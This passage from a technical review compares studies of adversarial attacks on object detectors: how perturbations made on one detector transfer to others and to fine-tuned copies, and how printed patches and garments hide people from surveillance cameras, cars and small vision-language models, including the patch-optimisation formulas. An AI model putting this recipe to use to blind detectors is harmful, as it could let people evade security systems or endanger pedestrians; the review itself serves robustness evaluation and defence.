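| YOLOv3-MobileNet | 3.8 | 7.6 | **43.4** | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| RetinaNet | 19.1 | 10.3 | 7.1 | **27.4** | 10.5 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
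| FCOS | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.7 | **18.3** | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 7.2 | **8.0** | 7.5 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| GLIP | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | **14.9** | 4.6 | 3.3 |

YOLOv3 with the small MobileNet backbone loses 43.4% to an attacker who has its weights, the most of the seven detectors, but only 4.4% on average to attackers who don't, the least of the seven. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that white-box and black-box robustness are unrelated. The correlation between the two across the seven detectors is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points.

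On average, a surrogate other than the target does only one to five percentage points more damage than noise does (see the noise column). Images made on DETR damaged GLIP slightly less than noise did. The choice of surrogate hardly matters, since the average damage each one does to the other six detectors lies between 6.4% and 8.0%. These numbers are consistent with an attack that barely transfers, and EBAD with a single surrogate was already weak in the white-box setting, so they can't show that the detectors themselves resist transfer.

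### Adding surrogates

EBAD was designed to use several surrogates, and its attacks transfer better when it does. In a wider test on all 5,000 COCO validation images, Nguyen and colleagues made one set of attack images with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, and another that added FCOS and SSD. EBAD queried RetinaNet during the attack in both cases. They then tested the images on more than twenty detectors. The table shows the relative drop in mAP, in percent, for some of the detectors that were neither surrogates nor queried.

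| Target | Noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | Four, small objects | Four, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 26.6 |
| DETR | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| YOLOv3-MobileNet | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| RTMDet, smallest | 3.8 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 12.9 |
| RTMDet, largest | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 7.2 |
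| GLIP, Swin-T | 3.3 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 3.5 |

On attack images made with four surrogate models, DETR loses a quarter of its score, nearly five times what it loses to noise. Grounding DINO loses 6% to 9%, or two to three times what it loses to noise. The smallest RTMDet loses 12.3% and one version of GLIP loses 13.6%. Nguyen and colleagues write that RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO all lose less than 10%, which is true for images made with two surrogates but not for those made with four.

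An attack's success depends on the mix of surrogate detectors as well as their strength. Attacks built using YOLOv3 and GLIP reduced DETR's performance by only 12.5%. They also harmed Grounding DINO less than attacks built using the four older detectors did, even though Grounding DINO, like GLIP, learned from images paired with text.

Using one member of a detector family as a surrogate can help an attack transfer to the others. FCOS with a ResNet-101 backbone lost 24.3% when FCOS with ResNet-50 was among the surrogates, almost as much as the ResNet-50 version's 26.8%. This doesn't always work. YOLOv3-MobileNet lost only 9.5%, although the standard YOLOv3 was always among the surrogates.

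Every detector in the table loses the largest share of its score on small objects (those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels). Grounding DINO with Swin-B loses 14.2% of its score on small objects and 3.5% on large ones. The overall score therefore understates the risk for a camera that watches for distant people or vehicles. However, Nguyen and colleagues do not break down the noise results by object size, so some of the gap may arise because any disturbance hides small objects more easily.

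### How far feature distortion carries

The results are different with OSFD. Winter and colleagues tested it alongside EBAD and CAA on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, using public checkpoints trained on COCO and an IoU threshold of 0.5 for counting a box as correct. YOLOX is a newer YOLO variant with a convolutional backbone. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN to outline each object, and DINO is a descendant of DETR and the basis for Grounding DINO. The table gives relative mAP drops in percent. An asterisk means the attacker used the target's own weights.

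| Target | CAA | EBAD | OSFD on YOLOv3 | OSFD on Faster R-CNN | OSFD on Mask R-CNN, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 |
| FCOS | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* |
| YOLOX | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
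| DINO, Swin-L | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

An attacker using OSFD with a single YOLOv3 checkpoint can cut the score of every detector tested except DINO by at least 84%, without interacting with the target detector. DETR's score falls from 80.3 to about 8, and YOLOX's falls from 87.5 to about 14.

OSFD does this with less visible changes. It changes any colour value by at most 7 out of 255, measured at the resolution the attack runs at. EBAD was allowed changes of up to 30 in this test, three times the limit Nguyen and colleagues gave it, and this higher limit probably explains much of its greater effect on DETR. The CAA images also use a setting of 30, but CAA applies that limit to each step rather than to the total, so its largest changes averaged 56. The pixel limit is also a poor guide to what people see. On LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference, the OSFD images average 0.17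 to 0.20, CAA 0.31 and EBAD 0.40. Winter and colleagues, judging informally, found changes hard to notice below 0.2 and saw artefacts above 0.3.

OSFD does damage largely by causing false detections. After the attack is computed on YOLOv3 and applied to DETR, DETR still finds and correctly labels about 31% of the objects, down from 92%. But its average precision for locating objects of any class falls from 83 to about 5, which can only happen if false boxes outnumber correct ones near the top of the confidence ranking. A system that acts on every confident box would respond to many objects that aren't there.

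### Are newer or transformer-based detectors safer?

Nguyen and colleagues see a clear trend towards smaller losses in more recent detectors. Winter and colleagues write that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors such as DINO. If this were generally true, a team could protect itself by choosing a recent architecture.

The OSFD results support a much narrower claim, that only one checkpoint, DINO with Swin-L, holds up well. DETR, which is built around a transformer, loses more than the convolutional YOLOX. Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone in this test and loses 85.5% to images made on a YOLOv3 from 2018. Winter and colleagues give DINO's largest loss under OSFD as 27.3% in their discussion, but their results include a drop of 40.2% for images made on the Swin-T model.

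A detector can seem robust until it is tested against a different attack. CAA and EBAD lower the scores of YOLOX and the Swin-T Mask R-CNN by only 11% to 17%, but OSFD removes most of their scores. DINO may likewise seem robust today only because no one has yet tested it against an attack that works well on it.

Size may also explain DINO's result. Swin-L is far larger than Swin-T, and larger models seem to resist attacks better even when the design stays the same. In the four-surrogate test by Nguyen and colleagues, GLIP's loss falls from 10.5% with Swin-T to 6.3% with Swin-L, Grounding DINO's from 9.1% with Swin-T to 6.1% with Swin-B, and RTMDet's from 12.3% for the smallest version to 9.8% for the largest. Newer detectors are also often trained on more data. No experiment here varies architecture, size and training data separately, so it is unclear which of them protects DINO.

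DINO also had an advantage because no attacker in the benchmark used it or a closely related detector as a surrogate. Winter and colleagues explain that the published code for EBAD, CAA and OSFD depends on older versions of MMDetection that lack such detectors. An attacker could avoid this limit by updating the code. Attacks built on the most similar surrogate, which shares DINO's type of backbone but not its detection head, already did the most damage.

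Transfer between close relatives can be almost complete. Nazeri and colleagues computed images on each of their four DETR checkpoints with projected gradient descent and tried them on the other three. They measured a transfer rate, the points of mAP that the new target loses divided by the points that the surrogate loses:

$$TR=\frac{\mathrm{mAP}^{\text{target}}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{mAP}^{\text{target}}_{\text{attacked}}}{\mathrm{mAP}^{\text{surrogate}}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{mAP}^{\text{surrogate}}_{\text{attacked}}}$$

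Attacks transferred between DETR checkpoints at rates of 94% to 109%, and swapping a ResNet-50 backbone for a ResNet-101 gave no protection. If attacks transfer as well between DINO and related models, an attacker could do far more damage with a DINO surrogate than with a YOLOv3 one, but neither study tested this.

In tests by Nazeri and colleagues, an attack on DETR with ResNet-50 lowered its score by 32.5 points on the strict mAP scale. The attack transferred to Faster R-CNN at a rate of 54.8%, which implies a loss of about 18 points. This is a large loss in absolute terms, though Nazeri and colleagues describe the transfer as limited. Their attack is older and simpler than EBAD but transferred much better. Under the same pixel limit, Nguyen and colleagues found that EBAD images from DETR lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only about 5 points on the lenient scale.

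The transfer rate can also mislead when used to compare attacks, because an attack with a higher rate can do less damage. One-step FGSM lowered DETR's score by only 12.7 points, and 66.9% of that drop carried over to Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN therefore lost 8.5 points, less than half of what it lost to the ten-step attack. Nazeri and colleagues nonetheless conclude that FGSM carries over best to Faster R-CNN, because its rate is higher.

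Larger detectors may make better surrogates. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) computed adversarial images on five sizes of YOLOv8, from n (the smallest) to x (the largest), and tested them on other detectors. On COCO, the YOLOv8x images reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 27.9 to 5.3 and RetinaNet's from 22.9 to 3.6. They reduced the mAP of a detector with a Swin-T backbone by 74%, from 32.5 to 8.6, while the YOLOv8n images reduced it only to 17.2. Here too, a detector with a transformer backbone lost most of its score to images made on a convolutional YOLO.

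It is unclear whether YOLOv8x is a good surrogate because of its size. The attack has no fixed pixel budget and keeps adding distortion until the surrogate fails, and larger models take longer to fail. Pham and colleagues print values for only one example, in which the correlation between the original and the attacked image is 0.9996 for YOLOv8n and 0.9436 for YOLOv8x. The YOLOv8x images may do more damage simply because they differ more from the originals, and the study has no noise baseline to rule this out. It also counts only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, so an object whose confidence drops from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as missed.

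The same study's results on PASCAL VOC are harder to believe. Attack images made using YOLOv8n reduce YOLOv8x's score from 64.0 to 1.25 on VOC, a drop of 98%, but the same attack reduces it by only 26% on COCO. Pham and colleagues take the VOC figures as evidence that the method generalizes, but they do not explain the difference, so the COCO figures are the safer guide for now.

Resistance to transfer does nothing, in any case, for a public DINO or Grounding DINO checkpoint deployed unchanged.

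### Attacks on fine-tuned copies

Teams that fine-tune a public checkpoint and keep the result private need to know whether an attack computed on the original still works on their copy, but there is little direct evidence on this.

As a control for their hardening experiments, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned COCO checkpoints of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on unattacked VOC images, then ran the same attacks as on the originals. Their description suggests that they reused attack images computed on the original checkpoints, though they do not state this outright. The table gives mAP before and after fine-tuning.

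| Test images | YOLOv3, original | YOLOv3, fine-tuned | Faster R-CNN, original | Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 75.8 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| EBAD, setting 10 | 22.0 | 48.7 | 28.9 | 38.0 |
| EBAD, setting 30 | 19.3 | 32.7 | 26.1 | 31.8 |
| CAA, setting 10 | 12.3 | 28.0 | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| OSFD on the same detector | 6.6 | 8.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| OSFD on the other detector | 22.4 | 23.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 |

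Fine-tuning weakens the two mislabelling attacks. YOLOv3 keeps 48.7 points under the milder EBAD attack, up from 22.0 before fine-tuning. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a better match between the training and test images, which makes the detector more robust. If they did reuse the attack images, the attacks could instead be weaker because the weights have moved away from those the attacker used. An attacker who obtained the new weights might then restore the attacks' full effect. Recomputing the attacks on the fine-tuned weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

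Fine-tuning barely weakens OSFD. YOLOv3's relative drop goes from 91.3% to 89.1%, and Faster R-CNN's from 95.7% to 95.5%. This may be because fine-tuning mostly changes how the detector turns features into labels and leaves the features largely unchanged, though Winter and colleagues do not test that explanation. A detector fine-tuned with a frozen backbone would presumably be at least as vulnerable.

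The last two rows also show roughly how much an attacker gains by knowing the parent. An attacker who uses the correct parent reduces the fine-tuned YOLOv3 to 8.3 points, while one who has only Faster R-CNN reduces it to 23.3. The fine-tuned Faster R-CNN falls to 3.6 with the correct parent and 6.9 with YOLOv3. Hiding which checkpoint a product started from therefore helps a little, but the attacker does serious damage either way.

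These two copies are an easy case for the attacker. All 20 VOC classes also occur in COCO, and both datasets consist of everyday photographs, so the detectors had little new to learn. A detector fine-tuned on X-ray scans or weld defects may differ much more from the original model, so the figures above can't be assumed to apply to it.

Studies of specialized detectors come closer to real deployments. In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) trained large and small versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on three public collections of maritime images, separately and in every combination, then attacked the detectors with images made on one another. They report that TOG attacks do transfer in this setting, although TOG carried over poorly between the two YOLOv3 implementations. But the surrogates were also trained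 on ship images, so the attacker has to gather data like the victim's and train a detector on it, which is more work than downloading the public parent.

In a similar comparison, Nazeri and colleagues attacked each of their four KITTI-trained DETR models with images made on the others and found transfer rates of 90% to 110%. Someone who retrains the same public design on the same dataset thus gets a surrogate almost as good as the private weights. This matters most to teams that fine-tune on a public dataset, because an attacker can repeat their training. The results give little evidence about an attacker who has only the COCO parent and no driving images.

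A team can measure its own exposure to the simpler attack because it has both the parent model and the fine-tuned copy. OSFD's code is public and takes 44 seconds per image, so computing 500 attacked images on the parent takes about six hours. The team could then run the copy on those images, and on images with random noise of the same strength, to see how much of the attack carries over.

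## Printed patches that hide people and objects

An attacker who can only stand in front of the camera can carry a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, but can't add a faint perturbation to every pixel. The patch can use any colours a printer produces, so the tight limits on pixel changes in image-wide attacks don't apply. However, it covers only part of the scene, and the same print has to work in every frame. Unlike a backdoor trigger, it works on a detector whose weights nobody has tampered with.

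### How an attacker makes a patch

Early physical attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all look alike. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) targeted people, who vary in clothing, pose and size. They used a printed square of about 40 by 40 cm to hide people from YOLOv2.

Their method starts with a square of random pixels. The detector runs over photographs of pedestrians, and a program pastes the square onto the middle of each person it finds. The detector then runs again, and the loss is the highest objectness score $o_k$ among its candidate boxes:

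$$L_{\text{obj}}=\max_k\, o_k$$

An optimizer then lowers this loss by gradient steps on the patch's pixels, as in an image-wide attack. The same patch appears in every photograph, so its pattern has to work on people in general.

Before each pasting, the program rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescales it, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. This technique is called expectation over transformation, because the attacker minimizes the average loss over many photographs $x$ and random distortions $t$. Two penalties keep the pattern $p$ printable:

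$$p^*=\arg\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L_{\text{obj}}\big(x\oplus t(p)\big)\right]+\alpha L_{\text{nps}}(p)+\beta L_{\text{tv}}(p)$$

$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{i,j}\min_{c\in C}\left|p_{i,j}-c\right|$$

$$L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{i,j}^2+h_{i,j}^2}$$

Here $x\oplus t(p)$ is the photograph with the distorted patch pasted on, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each penalty. The non-printability score $L_{\text{nps}}$ sums each pixel's distance from the nearest colour in $C$, a set of colours the printer can reproduce. In the total variation $L_{\text{tv}}$, $v_{i,j}$ and $h_{i,j}$ are the differences between a pixel and its vertical and horizontal neighbours, so this penalty favours smooth areas over speckle.

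Fine detail in a patch is of little use because a camera several metres away blends it into an average colour. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) therefore build the patch from a few thousand regions of uniform colour and let the optimizer move the borders between them. Their best patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100, the score assigned to the detector's output without a patch, to 16.3. The patch by Thys and colleagues lowered it to 25.0.

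A patch's effectiveness also depends on which score it minimizes. In digital tests by Thys and colleagues, YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people it had found before when the patch minimized objectness. It found 78% when the patch minimized only the "person" class score, and 87% when the patch was random noise. One patch that minimized the product of the two scores looked like a teddy bear, which is also a class in YOLOv2's training data. Such a patch may not work on a detector that has never learned that class.

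### Eleven models under one attack

YOLOv2 dates from 2017, so a team choosing a detector today needs results for newer models. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) trained a separate patch against each of eleven recent models, using that model's own weights. Three are closed-set detectors, which look for a fixed list of classes, and three are open-vocabulary detectors. The other five are small vision-language models (VLMs), which answer a question about an image by writing the coordinates of a box.

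The training set has 1,324 photographs, each showing exactly one person. The patch is a square whose side is half the shorter side of the person's box, so the head and limbs stay visible. For closed-set detectors, the loss is the highest "person" confidence. For open-vocabulary detectors, it is the highest similarity between an image region and the word "person". For VLMs, it is the log-probability of the token (a unit of text) that begins the box.

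Any square of that size hides part of the body, so some failures have nothing to do with the pattern. Liang and colleagues therefore test each photograph with a plain grey square first and define a conditional attack success rate:

$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}f_i$$

$G$ is the set of images in which the model still detects the person behind the grey square. $f_i$ is 1 if no reported box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the person when the adversarial patch replaces the square, and 0 otherwise. If a detector detects 90 of 100 people behind the grey square and misses 45 of those 90 behind the patch, the cASR is 50%, because the ten people the grey square already hid don't count.

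They sort the failures into three kinds: omissions, where the model returns no box; substitutions, where it returns a box around the patch; and displacements, where it returns a box that fits neither the person nor the patch. The table gives the percentages for 331 held-out photographs from the same sources as the training images, and for 999 street scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles, none of which were used in training.

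| Model | cASR, held-out | cASR, Waymo | Omission, held-out | Omission, Waymo | Substitution, held-out | Substitution, Waymo | Displacement, held-out | Displacement, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 38.7 | 62.2 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 80.4 | 53.5 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 18.7 |
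| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.4 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 36.7 |
| Grounding DINO, Base | 54.9 | 40.2 | 29.9 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 18.0 | 14.3 | 20.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 35.4 | 56.7 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 18.7 | 38.8 |
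| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 4.7 |

Five of the six detectors stop detecting more than half of the people in the held-out photographs. YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2, which don't use non-maximum suppression, both miss more than 60%, so doing without it doesn't protect a detector. With at most 331 images per model, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the difference between those two may be due to chance.

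The Waymo rates cover fewer people because street pedestrians are harder for the models to detect even without a patch. RT-DETRv2 detects 66% of them without one, and InternVL3-2B only 28%. With a patch, YOLO26s fails much less often on these scenes than on the held-out photographs, while RT-DETRv2 fails more often.

### Missing boxes and misplaced boxes

Liang and colleagues argue that omission is the least dangerous failure because the rest of the system can detect that no box came back. This is true for a robot querying the detector for a particular person, but a camera above a usually empty yard returns no boxes most of the time, so an omission there looks like normal operation. The benchmark does not capture this difference because every image contains a person.

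Substitution and displacement are harder to notice because the system still receives a box in the usual format. The error can spread to anything the system calculates from that box. For example, if a person is 200 pixels high and the detector boxes only a 40-pixel-high patch, software that estimates distance from box height would place the person about five times too far away. On the Waymo scenes, most of Grounding DINO's failures are of these two kinds.

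Displacement, however, is a broad category that includes even a box around the person's legs, if it overlaps the full figure by less than half. A burglar alarm that responds to any "person" box would still go off for that box, or for one around the patch. Only omissions count as failures for such an alarm, so Grounding DINO Base's failure rate on the Waymo scenes is 1.4% rather than 40.2%. But for a car that has to steer around the person, a badly placed box may be as dangerous as no box.

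### Low failure rates and badly fitted attacks

A buyer might conclude from these results that YOLO-World is the safest of the six detectors. But the rates depend heavily on the settings, starting with the confidence threshold. Liang and colleagues used 0.5 for closed-set detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones, then repeated the test with other values. At 0.1, the only value they tried on both groups, the order changes:

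| Detector | cASR at 0.1 | cASR at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2 | 78.3 |
| YOLO26s | 40.7 | 65.3 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7 | 61.9 |
| YOLO-World | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny | 4.5 | 63.6 |
| Grounding DINO, Base | 3.6 | 54.9 |

Grounding DINO goes from one of the more vulnerable detectors to the most resistant when the threshold is lowered from 0.4 to 0.1. At 0.4, the box threshold in Hugging Face's example code, the Tiny model's rate is 81.2% and the Base model's is 77.4%. The patch evidently lowers Grounding DINO's scores to between 0.1 and 0.4. Lowering the threshold may therefore be a simple defence, but the benchmark doesn't count false detections, and a system running at 0.1 would probably have many.

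YOLO-World's rate stays between 11% and 23% at every threshold, so the threshold doesn't explain its result. The model may be robust, or this patch may be weak. The attack used the same recipe, learning rate and number of training rounds for every model, and these settings may have suited some models better than others.

The VLM results show that a low rate can be misleading. MiniCPM-V 4.6 has the lowest rate on the held-out photographs, 9.2%, but rewording the request for a box raised it to 42.7% with the same patch. The attack is also poorly suited to three of the VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-2B, because they write coordinates as ordinary text and so have no single token whose suppression removes the box. When Liang and colleagues required an IoU of 0.9 instead of 0.5, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. The patch was shifting nearly all of the model's boxes slightly, and a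 loss that pushed the coordinates further away would probably do more damage.

A simple way to look for a better attack on YOLO-World is to try the ten patches made for the other models. If any of them works better than YOLO-World's own patch, then YOLO-World's patch was poorly fitted. Liang and colleagues tested only white-box attacks, so it is not known whether any of the other patches would work better.

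The high rates are firmer evidence, but only for patches applied digitally. The software pasted flat, sharp patches onto photographs, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%, and nobody printed or filmed the patches. A patch printed on a creased shirt could be much less effective. The results also don't cover crowds, where only some people may carry a patch.

### Patches tried on other pedestrian detectors

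A printed patch would be a more practical threat if it worked on detectors whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Thys and colleagues admitted that their patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Bagley and colleagues measured transfer digitally, using patches made on YOLOv2. The table shows average precision for people, where each detector scores 100 without a patch.

| Target | Random pixels | Patch by Thys and colleagues | Best patch on YOLOv2 by Bagley and colleagues |
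|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 92.2 | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.9 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.8 | 33.3 | 44.2 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.7 | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.5 | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4 | 80.7 | 77.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 51.2 | 50.6 |

The two smallest YOLOv5 models lose more than half of their score, but the largest scores only 8 to 11 points lower than it does with random pixels. Larger detectors also tended to resist transferred image-wide perturbations better. DETR loses about 49 points, but random pixels alone lower its score by 22, so comparing with the clean score would make the pattern's effect look nearly twice as large.

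*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven earlier patterns, all made for YOLOv2, on newer models. The tests used computer-generated pedestrians dressed in the patterns and placed in views from roadside cameras. With each of six patterns, including the one by Thys and colleagues, YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n, the smallest versions of those models, still detected at least 92% of the people. The seventh, AdvReal, lowered detection to 83% on YOLOv8n and 86% on YOLOv10n. Huang and colleagues' own pattern was the strongest, but it covers about 85% of the body, so it is closer to a full costume than a patch. It lowered detection to 64% on YOLOv8n and 67% on YOLOv10n, while YOLOv12n still detected 92% of the people.

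The paper's results for Faster R-CNN contradict each other. In one comparison, the YOLOv2 version of the pattern had a 79% success rate against Faster R-CNN, but in the transfer study, patterns made on YOLO models had success rates of 4% to 30%. Without an explanation for the difference, neither figure is a sound basis for choosing or avoiding Faster R-CNN.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger transfer. Its loss function attacks confidence, box position and non-maximum suppression together. Across eight detectors, including YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, mAP falls below 45 for every pairing of training and target detector, again with the clean score set to 100. The results for individual pairings are unusable because the text and the results table are inconsistent about which detector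 in each pair is the target. The paper also gives no result for a blank or random patch. Pasting a flat square onto a photograph is easier for the attacker than wrapping a pattern around a moving body, which may explain part of the difference from Huang and colleagues' results.

Attackers have two main ways to improve transfer. *T-SEA* (2022) needs only one surrogate and varies the input images, the surrogate and the patch itself during training, so that the pattern does not fit one model too closely. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains one patch on several surrogates and adjusts the weight $\alpha_m$ of each as it goes:

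$$\alpha_m\leftarrow\alpha_m-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial\alpha_m}$$

The total loss is the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, so its derivative with respect to the weight of surrogate $m$ is that surrogate's loss. The weights therefore fall fastest for the surrogates that still detect the object best. This stops one hard-to-fool detector from dominating the training, but it could leave the patch weak against detectors of that kind.

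Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, claim that a patch combined with image noise transfers even from image classifiers to object detectors. Their figures, in mAP on COCO, do not establish this:

| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.9 | 33.6 | 20.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 15.9 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 34.7 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 19.4 |
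| YOLOv11 | 45.7 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

The patch alone lowers each detector's score by 3 to 4 points, some of which may come from covering up objects. Adding noise lowers it by another 13 to 18 points, but the paper reports no result for noise without a patch. The noise alone could cause nearly all of the extra drop, or the patch and noise could make each other worse. Kumar and Agarwal had already made 2,400 noisy COCO images without patches for another experiment, so they could easily have checked.

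For a team that fine-tunes a public checkpoint, the most relevant test would be to make a patch using the original checkpoint and try it on the team's private fine-tuned copy. Neither Bagley and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues ran this test.

### Patches in front of a real camera

Thys and colleagues filmed people holding their printed patch and found that it seemed to work quite well if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. Later tests are more precise, though many are small. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tested a printed patch on bottles 40 to 54 cm from the camera, with only four outcomes, too few to estimate a success rate. YOLOv5 labeled the original bottle a chair from the front and a TV monitor at an angle of 10 degrees. It still classified two other bottles correctly, one with a confidence of 0.81, but put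 the boxes in the wrong place.

Yan and colleagues tested a 24 cm patch on a person at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, facing the camera and turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They describe success as consistently high from the front and acceptable at 30 degrees. These distances are shorter than in most surveillance, where few cameras are within 1.5 m of the people they record.

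*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a longer-range test from a moving car, which approached a pedestrian wearing an A4 sheet on the chest from 20 m away. YOLOv4-tiny detected a person wearing a blank sheet with a confidence above 0.9, but when the sheet carried the patch, it missed the person continuously for more than two seconds, from 4 m away until the car reached them. The car was therefore moving at walking pace. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 4 m in about 0.3 seconds, which is too late to brake, so avoiding a collision on a real road depends on how reliably the detector sees the person from further away.

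The most detailed filmed results come from Huang and colleagues, who printed whole garments and recorded ten videos with a surveillance camera mounted 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors. They counted a person as detected if the confidence and the IoU were both above 0.5. The detection rate for people in ordinary clothes was 100%. The table shows the rate, in percent, for their pattern and two earlier ones.

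| Movement | AdvTexture | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 8.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| Turning around | 21.7 | 23.4 | 17.6 |
| Swinging the arms | 61.3 | 52.2 | 29.3 |
| Walking | 53.3 | 57.4 | 35.6 |
| Running | 48.9 | 41.8 | 15.8 |
| Sneaking | 16.8 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

Huang and colleagues designed the AdvSerial garment for YOLOv5n, so this is a white-box result. All three patterns work best on someone standing still or sneaking, because walking folds the fabric and moves the arms across the pattern. With the best garment, the detector still finds a walking person in 36% of frames. At the camera's 25 frames per second, that is about nine detections a second, so an alarm that needs only one would go off almost at once. The average confidence while walking was 0.39, so a threshold below 0.5 would probably catch the person in more frames.

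Systems that follow people from frame to frame are easier to disrupt. In simulated traffic scenes, the longest gap in tracking grew from 10 to 74 frames for DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 for ByteTrack, which both depend on a detector's boxes. In filmed tests at 3 m, the garments made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most angles but failed almost completely from a few behind the person.

Bagley and colleagues designed a fairer way to compare patches. They showed each patch on a screen, which avoids the colour errors of printing, and attached the screen to a life-sized cardboard figure so that the pose, position and lighting stayed the same. They used a black screen and random pixels as controls, and varied the distance from 2 to 9 m and the horizontal angle up to 45 degrees either way. The patches generally weakened with distance, but erratically, with large jumps between neighbouring positions.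 With real people, the patches failed in most of the positions and rotations tested.

There is less evidence on how filmed patches perform against detectors they were not made on. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that printed textures made on Faster R-CNN worked outdoors against several detectors, including YOLOv8, under changes of pose, angle and distance. Its success rate is the share of frames in which the detector misses the person, including frames in which it would have missed them without the texture. Bagley and colleagues ran a similar test with their own patches but left out the figures because the transfer was "not good enough to be reported". If other groups also leave out poor results, the published success rates for filmed patches are higher than an attacker should expect.

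## Inputs that slow a detector down

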